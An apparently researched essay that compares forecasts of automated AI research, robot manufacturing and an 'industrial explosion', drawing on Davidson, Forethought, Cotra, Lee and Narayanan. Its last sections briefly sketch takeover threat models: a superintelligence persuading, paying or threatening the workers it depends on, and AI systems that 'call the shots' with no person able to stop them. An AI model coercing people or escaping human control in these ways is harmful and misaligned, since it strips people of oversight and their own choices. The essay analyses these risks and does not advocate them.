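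Robots wouldn't make AI progress fast straight away, though. Each GPT-sized jump takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about ten doublings, so if robots doubled the number of chips every year and nothing else improved, each jump would take ten years. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, which gives one jump every three years. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled roughly every 12 months with people doing the work, so an automated chip industry that doubled every year would only match that pace at first. But it could keep growing when a human industry ran out of trained staff, and speed up as the robots improved.

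Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only once robots are expanding the whole chain.
- In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly but stalls after roughly a thousandfold gain. AI then has to wait for better chips and more factories.
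- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten the delays in chip design and construction, so industry speeds up soon afterward.

In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, AI becomes far superhuman only after long delays and a lot of industrial growth.

### Why software would probably start first

AI companies can automate their own research more easily than anyone can automate a chip factory. AI research happens on computers, and the companies already have the data and control how their staff work. Chip researchers work for other companies and often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production also needs robots, which have improved slowly.

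Forethought adds that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can copy a finished AI model almost at once, but it would need years to manufacture millions of perfect humanoids.

These are good reasons to expect automated AI research to start before automated industry. But the research could then stall, so it won't necessarily reach superintelligence first.

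Cotra does not expect progress to stall. In Planned Obsolescence, she applies her thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants. Writing in 2026, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years (about 2028), parity perhaps a couple of years later (about 2030), and supremacy within another year (about 2031).

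She thinks the AI systems at the end of this process would need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and controlling robots. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee's worries about motors that wear out and tasks scattered around the world concern this step, which she treats as the easier one.

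Newer forecasts put the automation of research sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a late-2026 update in which all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to become capable of taking over AI research in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the research milestone in 2027 at a little under 50%.

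The forecasters relied most on a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This is stronger evidence than staff's impressions of their own productivity. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the next doubling will take less time, which an explosion requires.

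### Could the wider economy come first?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that AI can advance far ahead of its use in the world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss his view that systems such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents need to learn from their failures in real conditions. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

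If most abilities develop this way, AI would improve job by job as people used it. Sales to ordinary businesses would pay for more chips and factories. Machines might already be doing much of the physical work by the time AI surpassed the best people at nearly everything.

Narayanan's argument is convincing for booking travel, where mistakes cost customers money. It is weaker for AI research, because the experiments run on computers and the test users are the company's own staff. He allows for this exception in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), where he says his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves AI).

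He also argues there that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This could be true even if superintelligence came first. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. It guesses that AI will take about ten years to go from being able to do most knowledge work to doing half of it, partly because AI has spread faster than computers did. AI could also help organize its own adoption. Robots would presumably take longer, because they have to be built.

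Self-replicating industry doesn't strictly need superintelligence, since Binder's model assumes only AI and robots that match people at a competitive cost.

But AI that could run steelworks, chip factories and building sites could presumably do AI research too. The software loop would therefore already have been running, with millions of AI researchers at work, during the years it took to build the robots. Self-replicating industry could come first only if that research failed to produce superintelligence.

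Even then, AI probably wouldn't stay at human level for long. If chip production grew along with everything else, ten doublings would provide about a thousand times as many chips, enough for another GPT-sized jump without better software. Growth by replication therefore looks like a slower way of reaching superintelligence.

### When people become the robots

Forethought divides an industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs fully autonomous robot factories, and finally controls very small machines. The first stage could begin before robots work well, because it only requires AI to get better at thinking.

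Besides advising workers through cameras and microphones, much as in the society that Cotra and Lee imagined, AI would reorganize whole factories and coordinate large projects, changing the plan as conditions changed. Forethought estimates the increase in physical output as follows:

| Source of the increase | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one |
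| Better-run organizations | 3 | top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2 | office workers move to physical jobs after AI takes over their work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to "about 10X". This may involve some double counting, since top firms may be productive partly because they hire the best workers. They may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece wouldn't provide. Twice as many workers also wouldn't produce twice as much without more tools, though they could use the existing ones at night. On the other hand, AI might find better ways of working than the best people use now. A tenfold increase seems optimistic with today's equipment, but even a threefold increase would be very large.

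A robot industry that doubled every year would take a little over three years to match a tenfold increase in output. People could use the extra output from that increase to build the first large robot factories.

In this arrangement, the AI would plan the work and notice mistakes while people laid the cables, whereas in the Bun port, Sumner set the goal and stepped in when Claude went wrong. The AI would still need people's labor, but not their judgment, and it could replace an uncooperative worker with anyone able to follow instructions.

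### Machines too small to need a factory

Forethought expects robot factories to reach a point where they can't build large objects any faster. Smaller machines could keep speeding up, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can take in raw materials faster for their size. A cube a tenth as wide has ten times as much surface per gram. Bacteria, which can double in hours, are an extreme example of small size allowing fast growth.

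But bacteria are too simple to rebuild an economy. Forethought suggests that small replicators might have built-in rules for when to stop copying themselves and start making more complex machines, or might receive instructions from AI, but nobody has designed either kind.

Forethought places this stage after robot factories, but the tiny, partly biological machines that Cotra suggested in her debate with Lee might come before the factories. On this route, superintelligence would have to come first, because superintelligent systems would direct the research. The route also depends on how much those systems could learn from a limited number of experiments.

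Cotra finds it hard to argue that the probability is very low. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably work something out, but that it might take decades. Neither gives a probability for this route, and there is very little evidence to base one on.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, or by about 2036. The abstract of her January essay called it plausible within five to ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving, with a median estimate of 50 years.

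Their views on manufacturing explain less of this gap than one might expect. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. If companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year, and no robots wear out, the total would reach 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion during 2040, which is within Lee's range.

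Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about when such a prototype will exist. Lee's median leaves roughly 30 to 40 years for someone to build it and companies to solve other problems, such as recording what chip engineers know. Cotra suspects that existing robot bodies may already be nearly good enough, and her forecast also includes the chance that tiny machines make humanoids unnecessary.

Even a steady doubling isn't guaranteed. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most customers now buy humanoids for research or marketing, so current growth is weak evidence of demand for useful ones. But companies have invested little in automated production lines so far, and might invest more once the robots become useful.

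Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch over the next few years. Both would track the number of humanoids and the quality of their hands, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. But if specialized machines rapidly automated factories with few humanoids involved, Cotra would see progress, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were still doing the last few percent of the work. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot route.

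### Who would hold power?

A software explosion would favor whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms. Most AI computing power is in the United States, so Davidson and colleagues expect the explosion to happen there. They think it could concentrate power in one country or even one company. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence through their parts of the supply chain.

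An explosion that needed robots and factories would involve many more countries. Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states would have an advantage if they could expand industry quickly and regulated it lightly. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* is a fictional scenario in which China in 2028–2030 has a fivefold lead in energy, talent and robots but a fivefold disadvantage in capital and computing power. In that situation, the advantage would shift from the United States to China if software alone weren't enough.

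However, power might not stay widely spread. Forethought warns that if industry grew fast enough, a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage over other countries.

The order also determines whether people could withhold work that a superintelligence needs. If superintelligence came first, it would still depend on the tens of millions of people who Cotra guesses are needed to sustain today's AI. They could in principle refuse to cooperate, though a superintelligence might be very good at persuading, paying or threatening them. If self-replicating industry came first, people would have more years to see the change coming, but their work would no longer be essential by the time superintelligence arrived.

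Dependence on people wouldn't necessarily prevent an AI takeover. Paul Christiano (2026), who leads the Alignment Research Center, says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that there is a high risk of a takeover within three years, much sooner than even Cotra expects self-sufficient AI. He means a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and no person could stop them, which doesn't require machines that can reproduce without people.
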